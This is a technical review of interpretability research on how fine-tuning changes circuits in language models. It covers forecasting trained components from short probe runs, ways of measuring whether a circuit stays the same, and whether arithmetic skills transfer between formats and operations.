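The forecast depends on training roughly keeping to its initial direction. Chen, Zhu and Wang did not measure this separately, and most of the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers.

The most favourable result comes from *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), which tracks the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 500 steps. The weights follow a curved path, but in most weight matrices, movement along the single most important direction grows almost in proportion to the number of steps (R² above 0.98). The first 125 steps were enough to estimate that direction and extrapolate to later checkpoints. A forecaster could therefore predict the main component of the path correctly without predicting the whole path.

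*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) is less encouraging. A straight-line fit to the first ten checkpoints poorly predicted more than half of the parameter updates over the next five. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that success depends on how far the weights are extrapolated. Weights extrapolated from two checkpoints improved scores on a 2024 mathematics competition at moderate distances but made them worse at longer ones, because a small error in direction grows with distance. All three papers also extrapolate from much more training than a probe run on 100 problems would provide.

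For supervised training, the closest evidence is about a related condition. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, ask when a model's outputs change in proportion to its weights, so that the effect of a small step predicts that of a large one. This does not always hold in fine-tuning. They show that developers can keep a model close to this regime by adding a penalty for moving away from the base weights θ₀:

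penalty = (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Too large a λ can hurt performance because the model can hardly change. Our team could use such a penalty to make its run easier to forecast, but the penalty would also change the run somewhat.

The values of K give another reason to doubt that the method estimates the end of training. For arithmetic, Chen, Zhu and Wang found that values from 10 to 80 worked well. But the full run makes three passes over 100 times as much data, at 100 times the learning rate. If all its steps pointed the same way, it could move the weights up to about 30,000 times as far as the probe run. Many steps will cancel out, but probably not enough to bring that figure down to 80. K therefore looks more like a choice of how far to extrapolate than an estimate of how far training will go.

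They also needed finished runs to choose the range. They tried values of K from 0 to 100 and compared each forecast with the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model. Tasks on which the base model scored near zero needed a K between 10 and 80, while tasks it already did fairly well needed 10 or less. The published results for these tasks are therefore not quite proper forecasts, but a team could make one by applying this pattern to a new task without looking at the outcome.

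The length of the probe run raises a further question. On indirect object identification, probe runs on 1% of the data gave better forecasts than runs on 10% or 20%, and lower learning rates also helped. The researchers think that a smaller step leaves more room for extrapolation and picks up less noise. But if training kept to its first direction, a longer run should measure that direction at least as well. (With only one or two examples, forecasts became erratic.)

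### The results on arithmetic

To test whether the forecast helps, Chen, Zhu and Wang used it to decide what to train in Mistral-7B. In one version, they scored each individual weight (which they call a neuron), trained the top 20% and froze the rest. In the other, they scored whole weight matrices and gave higher-scoring ones higher LoRA ranks, which ranged from 1 to 32 and averaged 8. They then replaced the forecast with simpler ways of choosing. The table gives percentage accuracy on arithmetic after fine-tuning.

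| How they chose what to train | Single weights | Weight matrices |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (full fine-tuning) | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| At random | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Scores in the base model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Scores in the probe model | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Extrapolated scores | 98.8 | 100 |

The base model does contain some useful information. Its scores beat a random choice by 12 points for single weights and by 7 for matrices. The probe run adds another 31 points for single weights and 16 for matrices, and extrapolation adds 12 more for single weights but almost nothing for matrices. So most of the improvement over random choice came from about 100 training examples, not from the search of the base model.

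This agrees only partly with *Navigating by Old Maps*, where the base circuit had no advantage over chance on arithmetic in the same model. The arithmetic problems, circuit search and weight-update rules all differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A forecaster who uses a base circuit as a guide to training may therefore gain anywhere from nothing to about 12 points, depending on choices that have little to do with arithmetic.

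The extrapolated scores also depend little on how important each component is in the base model. Even for the highest-ranked components, the base score E(θ) was at most a tenth of the term that K multiplies, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how fast a component's score changes along the direction of training. The base model still matters because its activations and gradients are used to compute the sensitivity.

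Extrapolation's advantage grew as the problems got harder. The researchers varied the numbers from two to seven digits and the calculations from one to six steps. As either increased, accuracy fell steeply with the base or probe scores, but much less with the extrapolated scores. They explain that harder tasks require larger changes to the weights, which leaves the probe model further from the finished one. They consider the simpler methods good enough for easy tasks, and our team's sums within 300 would probably count as easy. Extrapolation also did best on five- and six-step problems in two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B.

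CircuitLoRA reached 98.6% on arithmetic in Mistral-7B, about the same as extrapolation, but it needs a finished fine-tuned model to choose its layers. A probe run may therefore replace the finished run for choosing layers, although the researchers suspect that LoRA suits such narrow tasks whichever layers it is applied to.

### What the models learned in these experiments

The arithmetic problems were multiple-choice. One asks for 80 plus 29 and offers seven options: a row of hash signs, a string of random letters, and the numbers 378, 54942, 388, 109 and 4. The model has to answer with the letter F. Knowing only that the sum is around 100 is enough to choose correctly, so heuristic neurons for the rough size of a result could suffice. Other problems require more than the rough size. One with two steps offers both 10823 and −10823, so the model must also get the sign right. But few of these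 problems would show whether a model can tell 299 from 298, which our team's model must do.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also report that Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic before fine-tuning was near zero. With seven options, guessing would give 14%, so the base model was probably not answering with an option letter. Much of what it learned in fine-tuning may have been the answer format. That could help explain why a very short probe run was so informative, since 100 examples are enough to show that the answer should be a single letter from A to G.

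The result for full fine-tuning is also strange. When the researchers trained all the weights, accuracy was 15.7%, barely above guessing, after three passes through 10,000 problems. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a much smaller model and got 79% on problems that required an exact answer. Something in the first setup evidently prevented normal learning, and training a random fifth of the weights nearly tripled the accuracy. The better choices of weights may have done well partly because they avoided whatever went wrong, and they might have a smaller advantage over full fine-tuning that worked.

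Another difficulty is that the probe run, at 1% of the learning rate and on 1% of the data, barely moves the weights. The component scores should barely move either, as in the toy example, so it is hard to see how such similar scores could lead to accuracies of 55.8% and 87.2%. The researchers also give the second figure, 87.16% before rounding, for a different method in their main comparison. That may be a coincidence, but their method scores 86.31% on language understanding in one table and 96.31% in another, so a copying error is possible. The second accuracy is also higher in the results for whole matrices, at 99.6% against 83.5%, and those results do not depend on the 87.16% figure.

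### Did the forecast find the right components?

High accuracy after guided training does not show that the forecast was correct. A more direct test is to list the 50 components with the highest forecast scores and count how many are also in the top 50 after full fine-tuning. Chen, Zhu and Wang did this for four tasks that involve no arithmetic: repeating a sequence of words, choosing "he" or "she", identifying an indirect object, and completing Python documentation. Over these tasks and both ways of scoring, the overlap was:

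- 18% to 26% for the base model's scores;
- 18% to 22% for the probe model's scores;
- 28% to 36% for the extrapolated scores.

Two unrelated lists of 50, drawn from more than 2,000 weight matrices, would share about one matrix. The base model's list shares around ten with the final list, far more than chance would give. Extrapolation adds two to nine matches, depending on the task, but still misses about two thirds of the final list. These misses may matter less than the count suggests, because it weights all 50 components equally, while the ten highest-scoring ones accounted for nearly 90% of the estimated effect.

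The probe run on its own did no better than the base model here. This is consistent with its small weight change, but it makes its large advantage in arithmetic accuracy even harder to explain. That advantage may have come from something other than a better match with the final circuit.

For arithmetic, the researchers report an overlap of 31.4% for the extrapolated scores, or about 16 of the 50 components. They give no figures for the base and probe scores, so we don't know whether the forecast improved on them. They compared the forecast with the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model. If that model was like the one that scored 15.7%, the forecast partly matched the circuit of a model that could hardly do the task.

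The forecasts are stable. When the researchers changed the random seeds, the probe examples and the values of K, the rankings of the top 50 components kept a correlation of at least 0.83. A team that repeated the procedure would get much the same list, whether or not the list was correct.

Even a correct list would forecast only which components will matter, not how accuracy will change on any task. (A probe run can also predict accuracy directly, without any circuit.)

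Forecasting where a model will change may not require any training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, put worked solutions to mathematics problems into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder shifted most. They then fine-tuned the model on solutions from the same collection. Of the 100 features that shifted most in fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that had shifted most with the prompt. This figure isn't comparable with the 28% to 36% above, because it measures how much features change, not how much they affect the answer. The method also depends on the model already being able to use worked examples, so it may fail on the new skills for which Chen, Zhu and Wang designed the probe run.

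## When is a circuit the same circuit after fine-tuning?

Prakash and colleagues compared heads and concluded that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, while Wang and colleagues compared edges and concluded that it forms a new one. The two studies used different models and tasks, but also different tests of whether a circuit had stayed the same, and those tests can give different results on the same model. Some of the dispute over whether fine-tuning amplifies or rewires circuits may therefore be about measurement.

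Researchers have used at least four tests of sameness:

- Shared nodes: the heads and MLPs of the base circuit also belong to the circuit found after fine-tuning.
- Shared edges: the connections of the base circuit also belong to the later one.
- Reproduction: the base circuit, running on its own inside the fine-tuned model, still gives that model's answers.
- Same job: each component still carries the same information or performs the same calculation.

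Counting shared nodes or edges requires only two lists. The tests for reproduction and for jobs need further experiments on the fine-tuned model.

### Counting what two circuits share

The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components that circuits A and B share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Top-k overlap instead takes the k highest-scoring components from each search and counts how many are on both lists:

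Overlapₖ(A, B) = |Topₖ(A) ∩ Topₖ(B)|

Either figure needs a comparison with chance. Suppose the model has N components and someone draws B at random. Each component of A then has a probability of |B|/N of being in B as well, so

expected overlap = |A| · |B| / N

Whether two circuits count as the same can depend on how their overlap is measured. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B and one of 175 heads in Goat-7B, with 54 heads in both. That is well above the 12 or so expected by chance, given Llama-7B's 1,024 heads (72 × 175 / 1,024). The shared heads make up 75% of the base circuit, so the two look like the same circuit by that measure, but their Jaccard similarity is only 54/193, or 0.28. Even if all 72 heads had survived, the Jaccard similarity would have been only 72/175, or 0.41, because the researchers kept so many more heads in Goat-7B.

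### One fine-tuning run, two verdicts

In an invented model, head A moves the first number to the equals sign, head B moves the second, and head C moves the plus or minus sign. Each head can feed each of three MLPs, which makes nine possible edges. Three edges score 0 both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doubles the scores of three others and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Edge | Score before | Score after |
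|---|---|---|
| A → MLP 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B → MLP 2 | 8 | 8 |
| C → MLP 3 | 7 | 7 |
| A → MLP 2 | 6 | 12 |
| B → MLP 3 | 5 | 10 |
| C → MLP 1 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose researchers keep the top three edges before and after fine-tuning. These are the first three rows before and the last three after. Both circuits contain all six nodes but share no edges, so the Jaccard similarity is 1 for nodes and 0 for edges. Researchers who compared nodes would report amplification, while those who compared edges would report complete rewiring. If they had kept the top six edges, the edge similarity would also have been 1.

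The other tests give different answers. If the effects of the edges add up, the base circuit supplies 24 of the 56 points in the fine-tuned model, so it reproduces 43% of the behaviour. But every head still moves the same information to the equals sign, so the circuit is unchanged under the test that compares the heads' jobs.

The node result is also very weak evidence. If a model has six nodes and each circuit contains six, the overlap expected by chance is 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, or every node. Pythia-1.4B is closer to this case than one might expect. It has about 231,000 edges among roughly 400 heads and MLPs, by the same count that gives 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The top 5% is about 11,600 edges. Every node has at least 390 possible edges, so even a random 5% would include practically every node. Two random circuits of this size would have a node similarity near 1 and an edge similarity near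 0.03. Wang and colleagues saw nodes enter and leave, so the real top edges must be more concentrated than random ones. Still, with circuits this large, edges are almost guaranteed to change more than nodes.

### Different skills overlap too

Node similarity can also be higher than edge similarity between circuits for different tasks in the same model, without any fine-tuning. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, such as naming a country from its capital or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Every pair of tasks had a node similarity of at least 0.25, but the edge similarity was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

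Chance is also a very low bar. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's circuit for addition and subtraction with its circuit for multiplication and division. The two shared 51 of their top 100 edges, 187 of their top 500 and 357 of their top 1,000. Chance would give about 4 of the top 1,000. So an overlap more than 80 times the chance level can still separate what most people would call two skills. (The figures also show the effect of the size threshold, since the shared proportion falls from 51% to 36% as the lists get longer.)

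A before-and-after comparison therefore needs two better reference points: the overlap between circuits for different skills in the same model, and the overlap between circuits found by two searches for the same skill in the same model. If the circuits found before and after fine-tuning overlap about as much as those from two searches of the same model, there is no evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

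### How noisy is a repeated search?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* gives the most detailed answer so far. It measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. A circuit search averages these scores over a few hundred or thousand prompts and then applies a cut-off, so edges near the cut-off can easily fall on either side.

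They then resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average similarity of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Rewording the prompts gave a similarity of 0.80. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2, and instruction tuning did not significantly change their stability. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity under resampling is above 0.8.

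Pandere and colleagues found edge similarities of 0.39 to 0.61 between base and instruction-tuned models. Most of that range lies below the 0.56 found between circuits from an unchanged model. But 0.56 is itself well short of 1, so noise in the search may account for part of the difference they found. The tasks and search settings differed, so it is hard to say how much. Wang and colleagues measured how similar Pythia's circuit stays when the problems change, which is close to the baseline they needed, but they compared it with a network of random weights and not with the difference that fine-tuning made.

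Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two variants of the same method found circuits with a similarity of 0.07. The circuits had only six and nine edges, so this means they shared one of 14 distinct edges. Circuits with thousands of edges might vary less. The study also covers three language tasks and no arithmetic, and it counts all edges equally, so similarity could be low even if the strong edges stayed the same and only the weak ones changed.

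The circuit found also depends on the corrupted prompts. When the researchers added more noise to the input, the set of important edges changed, most erratically at a moderate noise level. For arithmetic, using the same corrupted prompts before and after fine-tuning does not remove the problem. If the base model only distinguishes large answers from small ones, as Pythia may, comparing 7 + 12 with 7 − 12 tests a different skill before fine-tuning than after it.

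### Does running the old circuit settle it?

The reproduction test measures behaviour, which makes it look more decisive, but its score depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. By this test, the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit restore at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The original researchers had replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with averages, at particular positions in the text, and reported a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing edges instead raised the median score well above 100%, which means that the logit difference in favour of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Replacing activations at every position lowered the score. Some combinations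 of methods gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences before calculating a percentage, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

Such extremes are possible because faithfulness is a ratio that isn't limited to the range 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small Pythia model with a faithfulness of 3.48. The same circuit would score −1.48 by the formula that Wang and colleagues use, which penalises a circuit for overshooting. The ratio is least reliable when the full model's logit difference is small, which is likely on many problems for a base model that gets 18% right. Faithfulness before and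 after fine-tuning may therefore differ in reliability as well as in value.

Miller and colleagues also show that which circuit is correct can depend on the method used to test its edges. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, which implies that the edge belongs to the circuit. But replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so this method leaves the edge out. A researcher who used one method before fine-tuning and the other afterwards would therefore see a change in the circuit even if fine-tuning had not altered it.

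Prakash and colleagues avoided that mistake by using one method for all their models, so their comparison between the models is more reliable than the 88% figure itself.

### Keeping the same job

Testing whether components still do the same job comes closest to what the two sides disagree about. Prakash and colleagues did this when they showed that the added heads in Goat-7B also carry position information, and their cross-model activation patching supports the same conclusion. For arithmetic, a team could repeat Baeumel and colleagues' experiment in both models. If copying the activations of the same neurons from one problem to another changes only the units digit both before and after fine-tuning, those neurons still do the same job.

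This test requires a hypothesis about what a component does, and its outcome depends on how detailed that hypothesis is. Suppose a neuron responds to arithmetic results from 150 to 180 before fine-tuning and from 150 to 160 afterwards. Its function is unchanged if we describe it as signalling the result's rough size, but changed if we specify the exact range. The level of detail therefore affects the outcome much as the cut-off does when counting edges.

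### Measuring the change without a circuit

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, avoid the search altogether. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and, at each layer, give the same input x to the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part:

P = f_base(x) and F = f_tuned(x) − f_base(x)

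The split is exact because the parts add up to what the fine-tuned layer wrote. Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare the lengths of the two totals:

TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

They also multiplied F by a factor while the model was running, where 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Changing the factor improved scores by up to 5% on some tasks in a test of general knowledge, so F affects behaviour. On prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, TuCo was lower when the attack succeeded.

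TuCo has the advantage of needing no corrupted prompts or cut-off, but it measures only the size of the change, not its kind. If fine-tuning doubled the output of every layer, F would equal P and TuCo would be 0.5. A new mechanism that wrote a vector of the same length as P would also give 0.5. Comparing the directions of F and P would help to tell these cases apart, since they would match under pure doubling, but TuCo uses only their lengths.

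Weight patching is a way to find out where fine-tuning stored a change. A head can look important in activation patching merely because information from elsewhere passes through it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy the weights of one head or neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model, keep the prompt fixed, and measure how much of the difference between the models this restores:

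share restored = (R_patched − R_base) / (R_tuned − R_base)

R is the similarity between the model's internal state at a chosen layer and a direction that represents the instruction. The researchers find that direction by comparing the fine-tuned model's states with and without the instruction in the prompt.

On a task that requires answers in English capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two lists. Switching off a few of the middle heads badly damaged the fine-tuned model's performance, but copying their fine-tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. Copying the early neurons' weights recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons probably store the new behaviour and that the heads collect and pass on the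 signal. Their method somewhat favours this conclusion, because they copy all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four matrices.

If arithmetic works similarly, new weights upstream could change a circuit's edges a great deal while the heads along the route keep their old weights. Edge scores alone would not reveal this. However, nobody seems to have applied weight patching to arithmetic fine-tuning, and following an instruction about format is a rather different skill from arithmetic.

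Both methods need the finished model, so neither gives a forecast. Weight patching may come closer because it has a fast approximation, which multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of R in the base model. In Llama-2-13B, this reduced a search over neurons from about 20 days to 28 seconds, although only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method. A team could forecast which components will store the new skill by replacing the final weight change with an extrapolation from a probe run, and R with the score of the right answer. This forecast would be subject to the same doubts about extrapolation as probe runs.

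### Sameness that predicts something

For forecasting, a definition of "the same circuit" is useful if it predicts behaviour on skills that played no part in defining it, so a forecaster does not have to decide what the phrase really means. For example, our team could fine-tune Pythia on addition in twenty different ways, apply each of the four tests using only addition problems, and then measure accuracy on subtraction, larger numbers and word problems. If the runs that kept the same edges also stayed accurate on subtraction, and the others did not, then shared edges would be a good definition for this purpose, even if the cut-off were arbitrary.

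Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B both keep most of the heads in Llama-7B's circuit, but only Goat-7B improved much, so shared heads alone do not predict a gain. The 29 small transformers add with the same algorithm but through different routes, which suggests that a circuit's edges can change without changing the model's behaviour.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Hanna and colleagues, who took the circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each one on every other task. Node similarity predicted fairly well whether a circuit would work on another task (a correlation of 0.86), as did edge similarity (0.83). Most of this correlation came from pairs of circuits that had either very little or a lot in common, and similarity was a poor predictor for the pairs in between. For example, the circuits for naming capitals' countries and for naming categories (diamonds are gems) had a node similarity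 of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit achieved only 0.2 on categories. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. Transfer between arithmetic skills may well be just as one-sided, since a model that learns to solve word problems has to do the sums in them, but it can learn bare sums without learning to read a problem.

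## Do base mechanisms predict which skills improve and transfer?

Our team cares more about which problems the model will get right after fine-tuning than about whether a circuit stays the same. A base circuit could help if we could tell from it which failures fine-tuning can repair by strengthening existing parts and which ones need a new part.

### Weak heuristics and missing ones

Suppose a model has only two heuristic neurons for the sum 93 + 63. One responds to results between 150 and 159, and the other responds to even results. Each adds 2 to the score of every number that fits its pattern. The numbers 150, 152, 154, 156 and 158 therefore all score 4, every other number scores at most 2, and the model picks 156 one time in five.

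If fine-tuning doubles the output of both neurons, the five candidates score 8 and the others at most 4. The model is now surer that the answer is not 151, but the five are still tied and its accuracy is still 20%. What it needs is a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The five candidates leave remainders of 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, so this neuron favours only 156. (The model would need four more such neurons to settle the other answers.)

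Now suppose the base model already has the remainder neuron, but it adds only 0.1, while some unrelated neurons add 0.5 to 154. The model answers 154, which scores 4.5 against 4.1 for 156. If fine-tuning makes the remainder neuron ten times as strong, 156 scores 5.0 and the model answers correctly. Multiplying the output of every neuron by ten would leave the order of the scores unchanged, so the model would still answer 154. Amplification can therefore repair a weak heuristic if it favours the right neurons, but it cannot create a missing one.

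A team could turn this into a forecast. For a right answer r and a wrong answer s, the difference in score is

score(r) − score(s) = Σ gᵢ · aᵢ · (vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s))

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, vᵢ(r) is what one unit of that activation adds to the score of r, and gᵢ is a strength factor, equal to 1 in the base model. Pure amplification changes only gᵢ. In a real model, some neuron will add more to the score of r than to that of s by chance on almost any single problem, so the same factors have to work on many problems, including new ones. The team could freeze all the weights, train only the factors, and predict that the problems this fixes will improve easily in ordinary fine-tuning.

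IA3, one of the training methods Wang and colleagues compared, works much like this because it only rescales activations. It changed fewer nodes and edges than LoRA, which they attribute to IA3 having fewer trainable parameters. They did not use it to distinguish weak heuristics from missing ones. Such a test also involves some training, so it would be a kind of probe run rather than a forecast from the base model alone.

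Real failures can resemble the invented example. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models gave the right first digit of 592 × 392, which is 232,064, with high confidence. They gave the right last digit in only about 20% of samples, although it can be found from 2 × 2 alone. Guessing at random among the even digits would also be right 20% of the time. That match may be a coincidence, since this is a single problem, and the result does not show whether the models lack a heuristic for the last digit or have one that is too weak. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of solved and failed problems slightly favoured the second explanation.

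### The order in which digits improve

If base mechanisms determine improvement, the model should improve on digits for which it has a weak heuristic before it improves on digits for which it has none. Most of the evidence on learning order comes from networks that were trained from random weights and so had no heuristics at the start.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, the reverse of how people add on paper. Writing the answers backwards, with the units digit first, did not change this order.

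The researchers explain it by the statistics of the training data. If one of the four numbers begins with a 9, the total is likely to be large, so a single input digit already says something about the thousands digit of the answer. But if one number ends in 3, every last digit of the total remains equally likely, because the other three numbers are random. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

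I(first digit of an input; thousands digit of the answer) > 0

I(any digit of an input; any lower digit of the answer) = 0

The second quantity becomes positive once the carry is known. Suppose the units column carries a 3, so its four digits add up to between 30 and 36. If one of them is a 3, the others must all be 9, and the answer ends in 0. Zhao and colleagues think learning the higher digits gives the network some information about carries, which then makes the lower digits learnable. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit, the error rates for the lower digits mostly stayed near chance, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

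In one experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained relative of our team's model, on the same sums, and it also learned the higher digits first. If this held generally, a team could predict the order from the training data without looking inside the model. It would also count against forecasts based on number circles. GPT-J and Phi-2 usually get the last digit right even when they answer incorrectly after seeing a few solved examples, so one might expect a model with the same features to learn the units digit first. But Zhao and colleagues did not look for these features in Pythia-1B, so we don't know whether the forecast was wrong or didn't apply to that model.

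Networks do not all learn the digits in the same order. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer from scratch to add two five-digit numbers, and it learned the units digit fastest. The argument about single input digits applies to two numbers as well as to four, so it cannot explain the difference. The networks also differed in depth and training, and it is unclear which of these mattered.

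Qiu and colleagues also grouped the sums by the type of carrying they require. The network learned sums without carries fastest, then those with a simple carry, while its progress on carries that pass through several columns was slow and erratic. In a similar network for multiplication, they linked skills to individual attention heads. Switching off one head raised the average loss on basic digit products from 0 to 5.6, while switching off either of the other two raised it to at most 0.6. They studied both mechanisms and learning order in the same kind of model, but they found the heads after training, so they could not have used them to predict the order.

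Models tend to learn the outer digits of a product before the middle ones. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a transformer trained from scratch on four-digit multiplications learned the first and last digits of the answer earliest and the two middle digits last. The outermost digits each depend directly on one pair of input digits, while a middle digit depends on as many as four pairs. Without spaces between the digits, the network never learned the two middle digits, so the number format can determine whether a skill improves at all.

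The steps spelled out in the training examples also matter. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on worked solutions. The model first learned to follow the written steps and only later to produce intermediate results without them.

Our team should score each digit separately before fine-tuning. An overall accuracy of 18% may mean that Pythia solves a few kinds of problem completely, or that it gets most digits of most answers right but nearly always misses one. Pythia has much less left to learn in the second case.

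### Between symbols, words and code

If practice with bare sums helped a model solve the same sums in another format, that would be a modest form of transfer. Naganna and colleagues looked for a basis for such transfer in three Llama-3 base models. They wrote each calculation as symbols, as a short word problem and as Python code, and searched for the important neurons separately in each format.

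The three lists overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less when they were longer, so the most important neurons are more general than the ones ranked below them. When the researchers replaced the shared neurons' activations with averages, the models lost most of the signal for the right answer in every format, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. When they instead kept the shared neurons and replaced the activations of the other neurons in the later layers, the models kept nearly all of the signal for addition and subtraction.

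They then used problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. Suppose it gets 23 × 17 right in code but wrong in symbols. They ran both prompts, copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the code run into the symbol run, and checked whether the answer became correct. For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97% of the failures, with about 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication, it repaired 80% to 85%. For division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but was less reliable when they came from code. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost nothing.

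The experiment by Naganna and colleagues shows that the last stage of the computation, which turns the shared neurons' activations into a number, works in all three formats. They also conclude that a model fails in one format because these neurons are in the wrong state, not because that format uses a different circuit. The experiment does not establish this, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model has already found the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier can read the answer from layer 19 onwards, and most of the copied neurons are in that layer or later, so copying them may just insert the answer into the failed run. The symbol run could have failed because of earlier parts that the formats do not share.

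The shared neurons' functions also match only partly across formats. For each format, the researchers labelled every shared neuron with its types of heuristic. For addition, 54% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. Partial agreement was higher, with an average similarity of 0.75 between pairs of formats.

These results suggest that fine-tuning on symbols should also raise accuracy on word problems and code if it strengthens the shared neurons. Naganna and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so they did not test this forecast. The repairs they report were also in the opposite direction, from code and words into symbols.

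Their counts of correct answers show how much room there would be. The table gives the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model solved.

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The smallest model solves 73% of these multiplications in code but only 21% in symbols. Fine-tuning on symbols might raise symbolic accuracy substantially without improving multiplication itself, by getting the model to treat "23 × 17 =" as it already treats the same calculation in Python. Accuracy in code would then hardly change. A large gain on the trained format therefore does not guarantee transfer, and may only show that the model has learned to apply a skill it already used in another format.

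The effect of fine-tuning probably also depends on which parts of the model it changes. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work on attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token in simple prompts. Those heads alone were not enough for word problems and code. Fine-tuning that improves how the model retrieves numbers from a bare sum should therefore mostly help with bare sums, while improving the shared neurons should also help with other formats. A team could check this by training only the attention heads in one run and only the late MLPs in another.

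### Between operations

Circuit overlap is the obvious starting point for predicting transfer from one operation to another. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's circuit for addition and subtraction with two others, one for multiplication and division and one for number sequences.

| Compared with addition and subtraction | Shared edges in top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
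| Number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

If overlap predicts transfer, training on addition and subtraction should affect multiplication somewhat more than it affects sequences. The difference in overlap is small, though, and part of it may come from how the prompts are worded. The multiplication prompts ask the model to calculate an expression and give only the final answer, while the sequence prompts ask it to derive a sequence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found some of its largest overlaps between tasks that share a multiple-choice format. In its Gemma-2 models, one search method gave identical sets of components for Boolean logic and indirect object identification, two skills that have little in common. Individual neurons overlapped far less, so they may be a better basis for a forecast than heads and whole MLPs.

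Wang and colleagues report each fine-tuned model's accuracy only on the task it was trained for, so their study does not show whether the 51 shared edges helped or harmed multiplication. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one language task and tested them on another. Across 24 pairs of tasks, performance on the second task fell more when the two tasks shared more of their important components. None of those tasks was arithmetic, but the result suggests that overlap does not guarantee that training on one task will improve another.

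Much smaller networks provide a cleaner test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took four networks that had learned modular (clock-like) addition and fine-tuned them on new operations, with five random seeds each. Two of the networks had concentrated circuits, and two had more distributed ones. On subtraction, the networks with concentrated circuits needed 536 and 616 passes through the data on average, and those with distributed circuits needed 1,408 and 1,572. Every run from a concentrated circuit was faster than every run from a distributed one.

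The advantage did not extend to multiplication, for which the four networks needed 1,800 to 2,020 passes, while a network starting from random weights needed only 1,200. A likely reason is that a network can reuse its number circles for subtraction:

angle(a − b) = angle(a) − angle(b)

A model that adds numbers by adding angles on circles only has to reverse the second angle to subtract. Multiplication does not reduce to adding or subtracting these angles, so the existing circles are of little use for it and may interfere.

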